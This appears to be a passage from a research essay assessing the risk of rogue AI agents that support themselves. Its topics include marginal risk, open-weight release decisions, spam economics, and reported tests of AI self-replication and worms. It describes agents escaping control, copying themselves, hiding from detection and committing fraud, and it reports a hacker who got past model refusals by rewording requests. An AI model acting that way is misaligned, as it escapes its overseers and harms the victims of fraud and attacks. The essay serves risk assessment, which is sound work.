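6. Uncertainty and assumptions: a low estimate for this agent assumes that banks keep improving their defences, that agents mostly repeat frauds people already commit, and that there are few agents.

On these assumptions the scam agent would add only a small percentage to existing fraud, so its marginal risk is low. But a small percentage of a large total can still matter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. If agents raised losses from investment fraud by 1 per cent, victims would lose another $86.5 million a year.

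Using this test, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open models can produce such images of a specific person, and many of these models run on a phone. The researchers also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left part of the analysis incomplete. They acknowledge that their method can't account for dangers nobody has thought of and doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of a release.

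### Release decisions

The US government applied similar reasoning in July 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported to President Biden on open models. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concludes that the evidence was not enough to show that restrictions were justified, or that they never would be. It recommends that the government collect more evidence, including on how long open models take to match closed ones, and be ready to restrict access later. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) reports that the agency also considered it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits.

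NTIA warned that evidence of danger might appear only after somebody had developed or released a dangerous model. This is a particular problem with rogue agents because, if the first clear evidence is a population of agents already supporting itself, restricting the next model won't remove those agents.

OpenAI tried to get evidence before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The paper assumes an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time, who could retrain the model but not build a comparable one from scratch.

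Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with three other open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of dangerous capability. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but usually by a small margin. On cyber tasks it did no better than o3, and neither could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. They had not retrained the other three open models, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was.

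OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach the High level. Neither document covers whether the model could earn money, copy itself or evade removal. OpenAI also tracks self-improvement as a danger, but Wallace and colleagues did not test it because they thought the model was far from the High level and a little more training would not get it there.

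The cyber tests give some indirect evidence. The retrained model managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. An agent with these faults would struggle to run a business. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach a 75 per cent success rate on professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker can make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention. These findings are from tests of a model from August 2025, and open models have improved a great deal since.

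By mid-2026 some people thought open models had made restrictions on closed ones pointless. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The two models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got around each by rewording the request. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model, on his own machine. He concludes that governments should concentrate on improving security, because they can't keep dangerous models away from criminals.

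This argument is about what one more restriction would achieve. It may well be right about ordinary hacking, but it doesn't show that rogue agents would do little harm. If capable open models are already in circulation, a government has lost one way of preventing such agents, but the agents are just as dangerous. Uren also notes that criminals can't simply tell an open model to run a whole campaign by itself. A later open model that could do so would therefore add a new risk, even though restricting today's closed models might achieve nothing.

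### Small increases on a rising baseline

How much risk a model adds depends on what it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with a world that already contains the most dangerous models available. Suppose an open model that can support itself by fraud is released, and a second one follows a month later. The second adds little to the risk that existed just before its release, because agents can already run on the first, but together the two models account for all the harm the agents do when compared with a world without such models.

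A rule that allows small increases in risk can permit a large total increase. If each release may raise expected harm by 10 per cent over the one before, ten releases can multiply it by 2.6. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the last, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar warning. Wallace and colleagues accept the point and write that developers should also consider the absolute risk of open models, in case small increases add up to a dangerous level.

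Companies can also use one another's models as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks did so in some form as of October 2025. Under some of these frameworks, a company may relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that a criminal would use the competitor's model instead. Williams and colleagues doubt that this reasoning holds even for criminals, who may not know about the other model or may do more damage by combining the two.

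They think it is even less likely to work for loss of control, because each additional model is another chance for something to go wrong. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of causing loss of control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 per cent with two independent models and 9.6 per cent with ten. Agents running on different models might also exchange code and strategies after escaping.

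Marginal risk can also be misleading when the danger from each developer is high. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 99.2 per cent. If one stopped, the total would still be 96 per cent, so each can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects to this kind of excuse. It gives the example of a virus laboratory whose poor security creates a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, which would be intolerable however many other laboratories were equally careless.

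But marginal risk is the right measure for some decisions. A developer can't withdraw its competitors' models, and refusing to release a harmless model because the total risk is high wouldn't reduce that risk. The increases in risk from successive models also can't always be added together. If scammers abandon an old model for a new one, the harm from the old one falls, and defences may improve between releases. But a government deciding how much to spend on defence needs to know the total risk.

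Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) try to use both measures in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models. The framework recommends the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. It also recommends regular reviews of whether small increases have added up. It cites GLM-5.3, which went to vetted security partners first, then to a wider group through an API, and only later to the public as weights.

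The lighter checks could miss the models that matter most. Whether an agent can earn enough to cover its costs depends on prices and takedowns as well as capability, so the first open model that can support such an agent might be well below the frontier.

### What a comparison with human criminals leaves out

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. For agents that have to earn money to keep running, there is a clear way open release could make it worse, since no developer can cut off an agent that has its own copy of the weights. This suggests that escaped agents on open models will be harder to stop, though it doesn't show how often agents will escape.

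*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* distinguishes risks that AI makes worse, such as cyber attacks, from new ones, such as rogue AI. Marginal risk is a better measure for the first group, because there is an existing level of harm to compare against. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. A rogue scam agent belongs partly to each group. Its frauds resemble those that people commit, but there is little precedent for a scam operation that continues when no person wants it to.

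A human scammer may retire, go to prison, fall out with accomplices or decide the risk is no longer worth it. None of these stops an agent without an owner. Suppose two scams each cost their victims $100,000 a year. If the human runs one for three years, and the agent and its successors keep the other going for ten, the agent's scam does more than three times as much damage, even though the two do equal harm in any year when both are running.

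Sceptics could reply that having no owner also makes an agent easier to eliminate. When police seize a gang's servers, its members can buy new ones, but if defenders remove every copy of a rogue agent and freeze its money, it won't come back unless somebody launches another. Whether the agent outlasts the gang therefore depends on how well its copies hide and how many people want to replace it.

Ngo's comparison with stronger AI elsewhere has a similar gap. Even if other systems cause so much harm that rogue agents account for a tiny share of it, the agents' victims lose just as much. Stronger systems reduce that loss only if people use them for defence, which many organisations are slow to do.

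### Earning little and costing a lot

An activity can cost society far more than it earns, as spam does. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam email cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the roughly $200 million a year that spammers and the merchants who used them took in worldwide.

Spam took up people's time and caused them to miss important messages. *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012) reports that email companies also paid for filters and for more than five times as much server capacity as they would otherwise have needed. The economists note that the total cost would have been much higher if firms had not spent money on protection.

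The ratio is approximate because it divides American costs by worldwide revenue, leaving out costs in other countries. On the other hand, Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who discussed the paper at a conference, estimates the spammers' benefits at about $300 million, which would make the ratio about 67. Reiley and Rao's working paper, also called *The Economics of Spam* (2012), compares costs with profit instead of revenue. It estimates that the ratio for spam is about three times the ratio for car theft, which would make the ratio for car theft about 33.

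Rogue agents with the same small share of the economy could do very different amounts of harm, depending on how they earned their money. Suppose they took in $17 million a year, a thousandth of what scammers receive in cryptocurrency. If they earned it from activities as wasteful as spam, society would lose $100 for each dollar they earned, or $1.7 billion a year. That equals about 8 per cent of all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. If each dollar they earned cost others two dollars, the loss would be $34 million. If they earned it from honest translation, they might do no harm, and their customers would benefit.

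The higher figure would overstate what the agents add if other offenders would have done part of the damage anyway. With $R$ for the agents' revenue, $e$ for the cost to society per dollar earned and $q$ for the share of that cost that would have occurred without them, the marginal harm is

$$M = R\,e\,(1-q)$$

If $q$, the share of the loss that would have happened anyway, is 90 per cent, then only $170 million of the $1.7 billion loss is added. $q$ is probably high for crimes that many criminals already commit, such as phishing, because a new phisher takes many of its victims from other phishers.

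But some damage depends on the number of attempts, regardless of who succeeds. When cheaper software leads people to put more effort into phishing, as in Herley and Florêncio's model, victims may lose less money while everyone has more messages to filter and delete. Many unprofitable agents could therefore be a greater nuisance than a few profitable ones.

Spam's ratio is also an average, and the next spammer may cost less than the average one because a company that already has a filter doesn't need another for 1 per cent more spam. With a new kind of threat, the first few agents could instead cost more than the average, because they might force thousands of firms to buy protection they didn't need before. A single operation can also make up much of the problem. According to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), worldwide email traffic fell by a third when one big spammer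 was taken down in 2009.

### Agents that want more than an income

An agent whose only goal is to keep running has some reason to limit the damage it does. It needs victims who can still pay and computers that still work, and a disaster would bring investigators. Spam shows that this restraint may be weak, since spammers don't suffer the harm they cause, but such an agent still gains nothing from destruction itself.

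An agent with destructive aims would treat profit as a means to them. It might get such aims from a person who launches it and then loses control of it, or from a failure of training. It could do honest work for a year, without complaints from customers, and save the profit. Suppose 250 copies each have a surplus of $12 a day. Together they would save about $1.1 million in a year, within the range that Wallace and colleagues assumed for a well-funded attacker. The money might not buy much capability, since the expensive retraining by Wallace and colleagues barely improved the model's cyber skills. But it could also pay for stolen passwords, human accomplices or a long series of attempts.

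Rogue agents' income would not indicate how much damage they could do. An agent could wipe a hospital's records, for example, and earn nothing from it. If competition eliminated rogue agents' profits, they may have to stop, but they could instead spend what they had left on one attack, because with no future income they would have little to lose.

We don't know how common destructive agents would be. Few people want to cause mass destruction, and most of the experimental evidence is about agents that spend money badly. If destructive agents are very rare, a small population may contain none. But average behaviour can't show that the harm would be low if one exceptional agent could cause most of the damage.

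### When would the harm stay low?

The low-harm claim would hold if defenders contained outbreaks quickly, each agent could do only limited damage and agents could not accumulate resources. Suppose an outbreak starts with $n_0$ agents, each does $d$ dollars of damage a day, and their number grows at a daily rate $g$ after takedowns. If defenders remove them all after $T$ days, the total damage is

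$$D = d\,n_0\,\frac{e^{gT}-1}{g}$$

With ten agents at the start and $100 of damage per agent per day, the results are:

| Daily growth | Removed after 30 days | After 180 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2% | $41,000 | $1.8 million | $74 million |
| 0 | $30,000 | $180,000 | $365,000 |
| −2% | $23,000 | $49,000 | $50,000 |

If takedowns outpace new copies, the damage stays below $50,000 even without an organised final clean-up. If the population grows, most of the damage comes late, so quick containment matters far more than the outbreak's initial size.

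Police takedowns of human criminals' online services have had mixed results. Uren reports that Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, disrupted the malware service Bumblebee in May 2024, but it was back by October. Two other services also returned, SystemBC within three months and DanaBot within six. The takedowns still slowed criminals down and made them distrust one another, and the police sometimes came back for a second round. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn. Repeated takedowns could keep a rogue population small, but the continuing effort they required would be part of the harm it caused.

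Limited damage per agent matters because the formula uses an average, which rare disasters can raise. If each agent had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, the expected damage from that alone would be $100,000 per agent, as much as the agent would otherwise do in 1,000 days. Backups, limits on transfers and separate networks for critical machinery can reduce the worst-case damage. Tse and colleagues also mention requiring companies that make DNA to check customers' orders, which would obstruct both human attackers and agents.

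The sceptics' economic argument is most useful for the last condition. If competition drives an agent's profit to zero, the agent can't save for a larger attack or pay for more copies. But an agent that finds a temporary niche may build up reserves before rivals arrive, as the original Spore.fun agent did. It could also collect stolen passwords, false identities and accounts with good reputations, none of which would appear as income. Defenders would have to find and cancel these as well as shut down the machines, or any surviving copy could use them to start again.

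## What evidence would show that the sceptics are wrong?

An experiment could refute the no-survival claim by producing a single agent that supports itself. The small-share claim is harder to test because investigators have to count agents that are trying to hide. To test the low-harm claim, they also have to work out what damage would have happened without the agents.

### An agent with audited accounts

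The sceptics would be wrong about survival if an agent on an open model stayed in profit for months without human funding, and an outsider had checked its accounts. The audit has to include the value of people's time as well as the bills. Suppose an agent earns $30 a day and pays $24 for a GPU, which leaves $6 a day before counting anyone's time. If somebody spends an hour a week logging in to websites for it, and that hour is worth $50, the agent loses $1.14 a day.

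Some agents will also do well by luck. If an agent with no real advantage has an even chance of finishing each month ahead, one in 64 will have six good months in a row. Among 1,000 hobbyists' agents that is about 16, and their owners are the most likely to post their results. An auditor should therefore enrol agents before they start trading and publish the results for all of them.

A rogue agent also has to replace the copies it loses. The auditor could, for example, switch off a copy without warning every ten days and see whether the others can pay for a new one and start it without help. The agent in this test wouldn't be rogue, because the auditor could stop it at any time, which also makes the experiment reasonably safe.

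METR or UK AISI could run a trial like this. They would need the hosting bills, the wallet records and a full log of the agent's messages, and most published accounts lack at least one of these. A public blockchain shows what a wallet received but not who paid for the model. Tests of separate skills can't replace a trial. Black and colleagues found that models were consistently good at tasks such as using a cloud provider's website but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. Even a model that passed every task might fail to combine the skills.

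People could fake a success. Someone selling software for "autonomous businesses" might secretly choose the agent's products, or get friends to buy them. Sealed hardware like that used in Spore.fun could show that nobody had altered the agent's program, but an auditor would still have to check that the customers were real.

Failed trials support the sceptics' argument only if the agents fail for the reasons the sceptics give. Researchers could run pairs of agents that are identical except that one uses an open model and the other the best closed one. If only the closed model's agent survives, weaker models are a handicap. If both go bankrupt because they buy stock that nobody wants, the trial is not evidence about competition. The strongest evidence for the sceptics would be a group of agents that made money in a new line of work and then lost that income as firms entered the same market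 with similar models. Marketplaces such as Upwork could look for this pattern in their records of bids and prices.

Researchers can't let an agent defraud real people, so no lawful trial can show that agents would fail to live off crime. Evidence on that has to come from investigators.

### Counting copies

If rogue agents replaced their losses for a year, that would refute the claim that they cannot survive, but not the claim that their share will stay small. Refuting the second claim would require evidence that they kept growing faster than lawful AI, or that they already held a noticeable share of rented computing power or fraud revenue. One per cent of the $17 billion that scammers may have taken in cryptocurrency in 2025, for example, would be $170 million a year. Chainalysis could trace payments on that scale, and cloud providers know how much computing power each customer rents, but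 neither can tell from these records alone whether a person controls an account.

Investigators can estimate how many agents they have missed by comparing two independent searches, as biologists do when they count fish in a lake. If one search finds $n_1$ agents, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ agents turn up in both, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose cloud providers find 40 agents and a security company finds 50, including ten that the providers also found. The estimated total is 200 agents, of which 120 are still undiscovered. This estimate will be too low if both searches tend to catch the same careless agents.

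If an AI worm's attacks on a fixed set of decoy machines kept rising for months while takedowns also rose, copies of the worm would probably be appearing faster than defenders removed them. A company such as GreyNoise, which monitors attack traffic across the internet, could count these attacks. The number of takedowns is a poor guide to growth by itself, because it also rises when police work harder.

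An AI worm is easier to notice than ordinary malware because it has to carry a model. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that a newly infected device would receive several gigabytes of data, and that a worm can't both spread quickly and stay hidden. A model with 9 billion parameters is about 4.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, and takes half an hour to send over a home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits a second. Internet providers could look for television boxes that suddenly start sending files of that size.

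Scripps News reports in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that Anthropic compares the threat to Kimwolf, a network of more than 2 million hijacked devices. Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double within days. If it doubled every five days, a worm that started on one device would take about 105 days to reach 2 million. Defenders would have months to notice it, although they might never notice a worm that stopped at a few hundred devices.

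Large numbers of bots run by criminals could be mistaken for rogue agents. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that Google found a contractor building a platform to manage over 100,000 accounts, with automated agents running thousands of fake personas. Those accounts could look like a huge population of rogue agents, but a person controls them all. The same article describes thieves who took over companies' cloud and AI accounts in 2026, ran up bills of more than $100,000 a day and resold the access. A rogue agent that stole computing power could leave its victims with similar bills.

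A cloud provider may also prefer not to report what it finds. In Ånestrand's *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), a fictional scenario, a provider notices several accounts using cryptocurrency to buy large amounts of computing for memory-intensive programs, and realises that the customer may be an AI. The authorities would probably confiscate the machines without compensation, so somebody at the company copies the model's weights and sells access to them. Even a more honest provider has little reason to report a customer who pays on time, so a low number of reports would be weak evidence that rogue agents are rare.

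The sceptics would have a stronger case if investigators found a population of rogue agents and saw it shrink, or grow more slowly than lawful AI, over several years.

### Tracing the damage

The low-harm claim would be false if rogue agents did serious damage that existing attackers would not have done. A very large loss would not by itself prove this. Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that two worms released in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively, long before AI agents could have launched them. To show that a rogue agent had added to the harm, investigators would need to estimate how often people would launch such attacks anyway.

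That rate may soon rise. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked about 20 cybersecurity experts and forecasters how likely it was that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. The median estimate roughly tripled under the assumption that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the most powerful kind of exploit, which spreads through widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. The sample was small, and the question was about people who use AI rather than rogue agents. But if more people can launch worms, a worm with no visible owner is more likely to belong to someone who is hiding.

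One sign that an agent had done damage on its own would be an attack that kept finding new targets after police arrested the person who launched it. Another would be an attack on victims that people usually leave alone. In Ånestrand's scenario, destructive agents attack disaster relief operations, which are poorly defended because human attackers normally ignore them.

Police and companies that investigate break-ins, such as Google's subsidiary Mandiant, are best placed to look for these signs. Insurers could help estimate the losses. The FBI's figures on crimes involving AI don't separate agents with owners from those without, and Halstead and Righetti describe the data on damage from past worms as limited.

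A victim who sees only the attack could easily mistake an agent that has an owner for a rogue one. In 2026, Google's investigators found a system called exploit_agent, which compared software before and after each security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked without human intervention. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that this was the first such attack Google had observed. The system ran partly on models hosted on the attacker's own equipment. Google had also found the server, whose files suggested an operator interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The agent had an owner, so the case doesn't count against any of the sceptics' conclusions.

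Low damage from a first outbreak would be weak evidence that rogue agents do little harm, because the outbreak might have ended by luck. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because its code happened to contain a way to switch it off, and Halstead and Righetti think worse versions of the 2017 worms could have caused about $100 billion of damage. Several outbreaks that ordinary defences contained, with losses no worse than those from ordinary malware, would be much stronger evidence.

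### How much does it mean to find nothing?

Anthropic had not seen a full rogue replicator by October 2026, according to Scripps News, and no confirmed case appears to have become public by early December. What follows from this depends on how good detection is. If somebody thinks there is a probability $p$ that rogue agents exist, and investigators would have found them with probability $d$, then after a search that finds nothing the probability should fall to

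$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

Suppose $p$ is 30 per cent and investigators find no agents. The probability that the agents exist falls to 4 per cent if investigators would have found them nine times out of ten, but only to 28 per cent if they would have found them one time in ten.

The chance of finding at least one agent also depends on how many there are. The table shows the probability that investigators find none, if each agent independently has the same chance of discovery.

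| Number of agents | 1 in 10,000 chance each | 1 in 1,000 chance each | 1 in 100 chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Finding nothing is therefore strong evidence against a population of 100,000, even if detection is very poor, but hardly any evidence against a population of ten. It supports the small-share claim more than the no-survival claim, which a single hidden lineage would refute. This reasoning assumes that agents are detected independently of one another. If they all run on the same model and hide in the same way, investigators could miss every one of them. Investigators could also find an agent and wrongly assume that it has an owner.

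Nobody seems to know the detection rate, but researchers could measure it. They could get permission from managers at several cloud providers to run harmless test agents under false identities, without telling the staff who look for suspicious customers. If the staff caught 18 of 20, the true rate would probably be between 68 and 99 per cent. That estimate would still be too high for real rogue agents if those still running are the ones that hide best.

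Detection now depends partly on luck. Google's investigators could examine exploit_agent because its operator had left the server exposed to the internet, and a more careful operator might have escaped notice. According to TechRadar, Google also says current attack tools give up stealth for speed and expects them to become stealthier. If that happens, a year without discoveries will be weaker evidence than it is today.

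### Forecasts compared with events

Ånestrand's scenario is the most detailed public forecast. In it, a company releases an open model in mid-2026 that can copy itself across cloud providers, and by November about 100,000 copies are running out of control. Of these, 70 per cent are trying to earn money, 20 per cent are waging cyberwarfare, 7 per cent have miscellaneous goals and 3 per cent are destructive. The number of copies reaches about a million by April 2027.

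Nothing like this seems to have happened by December 2026. If each of the 70,000 agents seeking income had rented one GPU at a dollar an hour, together they would have needed $613 million a year, or about 3.6 per cent of what scammers are thought to take in cryptocurrency, and somebody would probably have noticed. Ånestrand also uses "rogue" more broadly than the sceptics do. Most of the income-seeking agents in the scenario send money to the people who launched them, so the number of unsponsored agents is well below 70,000.

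The forecast's failure doesn't show that competition holds rogue agents back, because open models may not have been capable enough. In Anthropic's tests, an agent running on the open model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on the devices rather than copying itself. The researchers had left the devices without password protection. None of the other open models could complete the process without GLM-5.2's help. Models good enough to spread this way are still too big to run on cheap household devices.

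According to Scripps News, Anthropic thinks small models may match GLM-5.2 before 2027. Other researchers could check this by repeating the test with each new small model. Agents may also improve without a better model. In one test where copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, the success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. But success on unprotected devices would not show that a worm could spread through the real internet or survive efforts to remove it.

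A language-model worm in the wild would refute the no-survival claim only if it kept replacing its losses after its creator stopped helping it. A commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* predicted that such a worm would appear in the wild by July 2027, and that prediction is still open. The commenter cited a worm built by Guan and colleagues, which took control of 73.8 per cent of an isolated test network in seven days, according to TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*. Trevor Horwitz, the security chief at TrustNet, told TechTarget that a worm would find it harder to spread through real company networks because they are messier than a laboratory's. He thought attackers were more likely to use AI to improve parts of an attack, such as phishing and choosing which flaw to exploit. The commenter expected some kind of equilibrium, because too many agents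 would deprive one another of resources.

In another LessWrong discussion, early in 2026, a participant gave a less than 20 per cent chance that self-replicating agents would cause serious harm that year, excluding scams started by people. With a few weeks of the year left, no such harm was publicly known. This is a weak test, since a forecast of 1 per cent would look equally right. Another participant said they had probably been wrong to think that agents like OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, could spiral out of control within weeks or months. The agents had not been autonomous enough, though this participant thought they were close.

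Forecasting sites host related questions, but few people took part and the answers would not settle the dispute. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25 per cent chance in May 2026 that a loss of control would cause more than $100 million of damage that year. The answer could be "yes" because of an agent that escaped its developer's supervision while running on the developer's own computers, which would not be a rogue agent in the strict sense. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* gave an 82 per cent chance in April 2025 that an AI would copy itself to at least 50 devices before 2030 without continued human control. That question is closer to the sceptics' claims, but a worm that reached 50 devices and disappeared the same day could also count.

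Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) had an estimate of 13 May 2026, based on only three forecasters. On 7 May researchers published what they described as the first demonstration of an AI breaking into a machine and copying itself there without help. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that the researchers had told the models to replicate and had given them deliberately vulnerable targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the journalist Ezra Klein that AI might be able to "replicate and survive in the wild" between 2025 and 2028, as quoted in Manifold's *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates*. Nobody had tested whether the models in the May study could survive after replicating.

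Some forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median expert in Halstead and Righetti's survey thought AI would not enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the most powerful exploits until 2031. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, said 2029. Both groups answered before Claude Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has enabled this yet, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards is public. But they find it hard to rule out that an equally capable open model would, and they now regard both dates as conservative.
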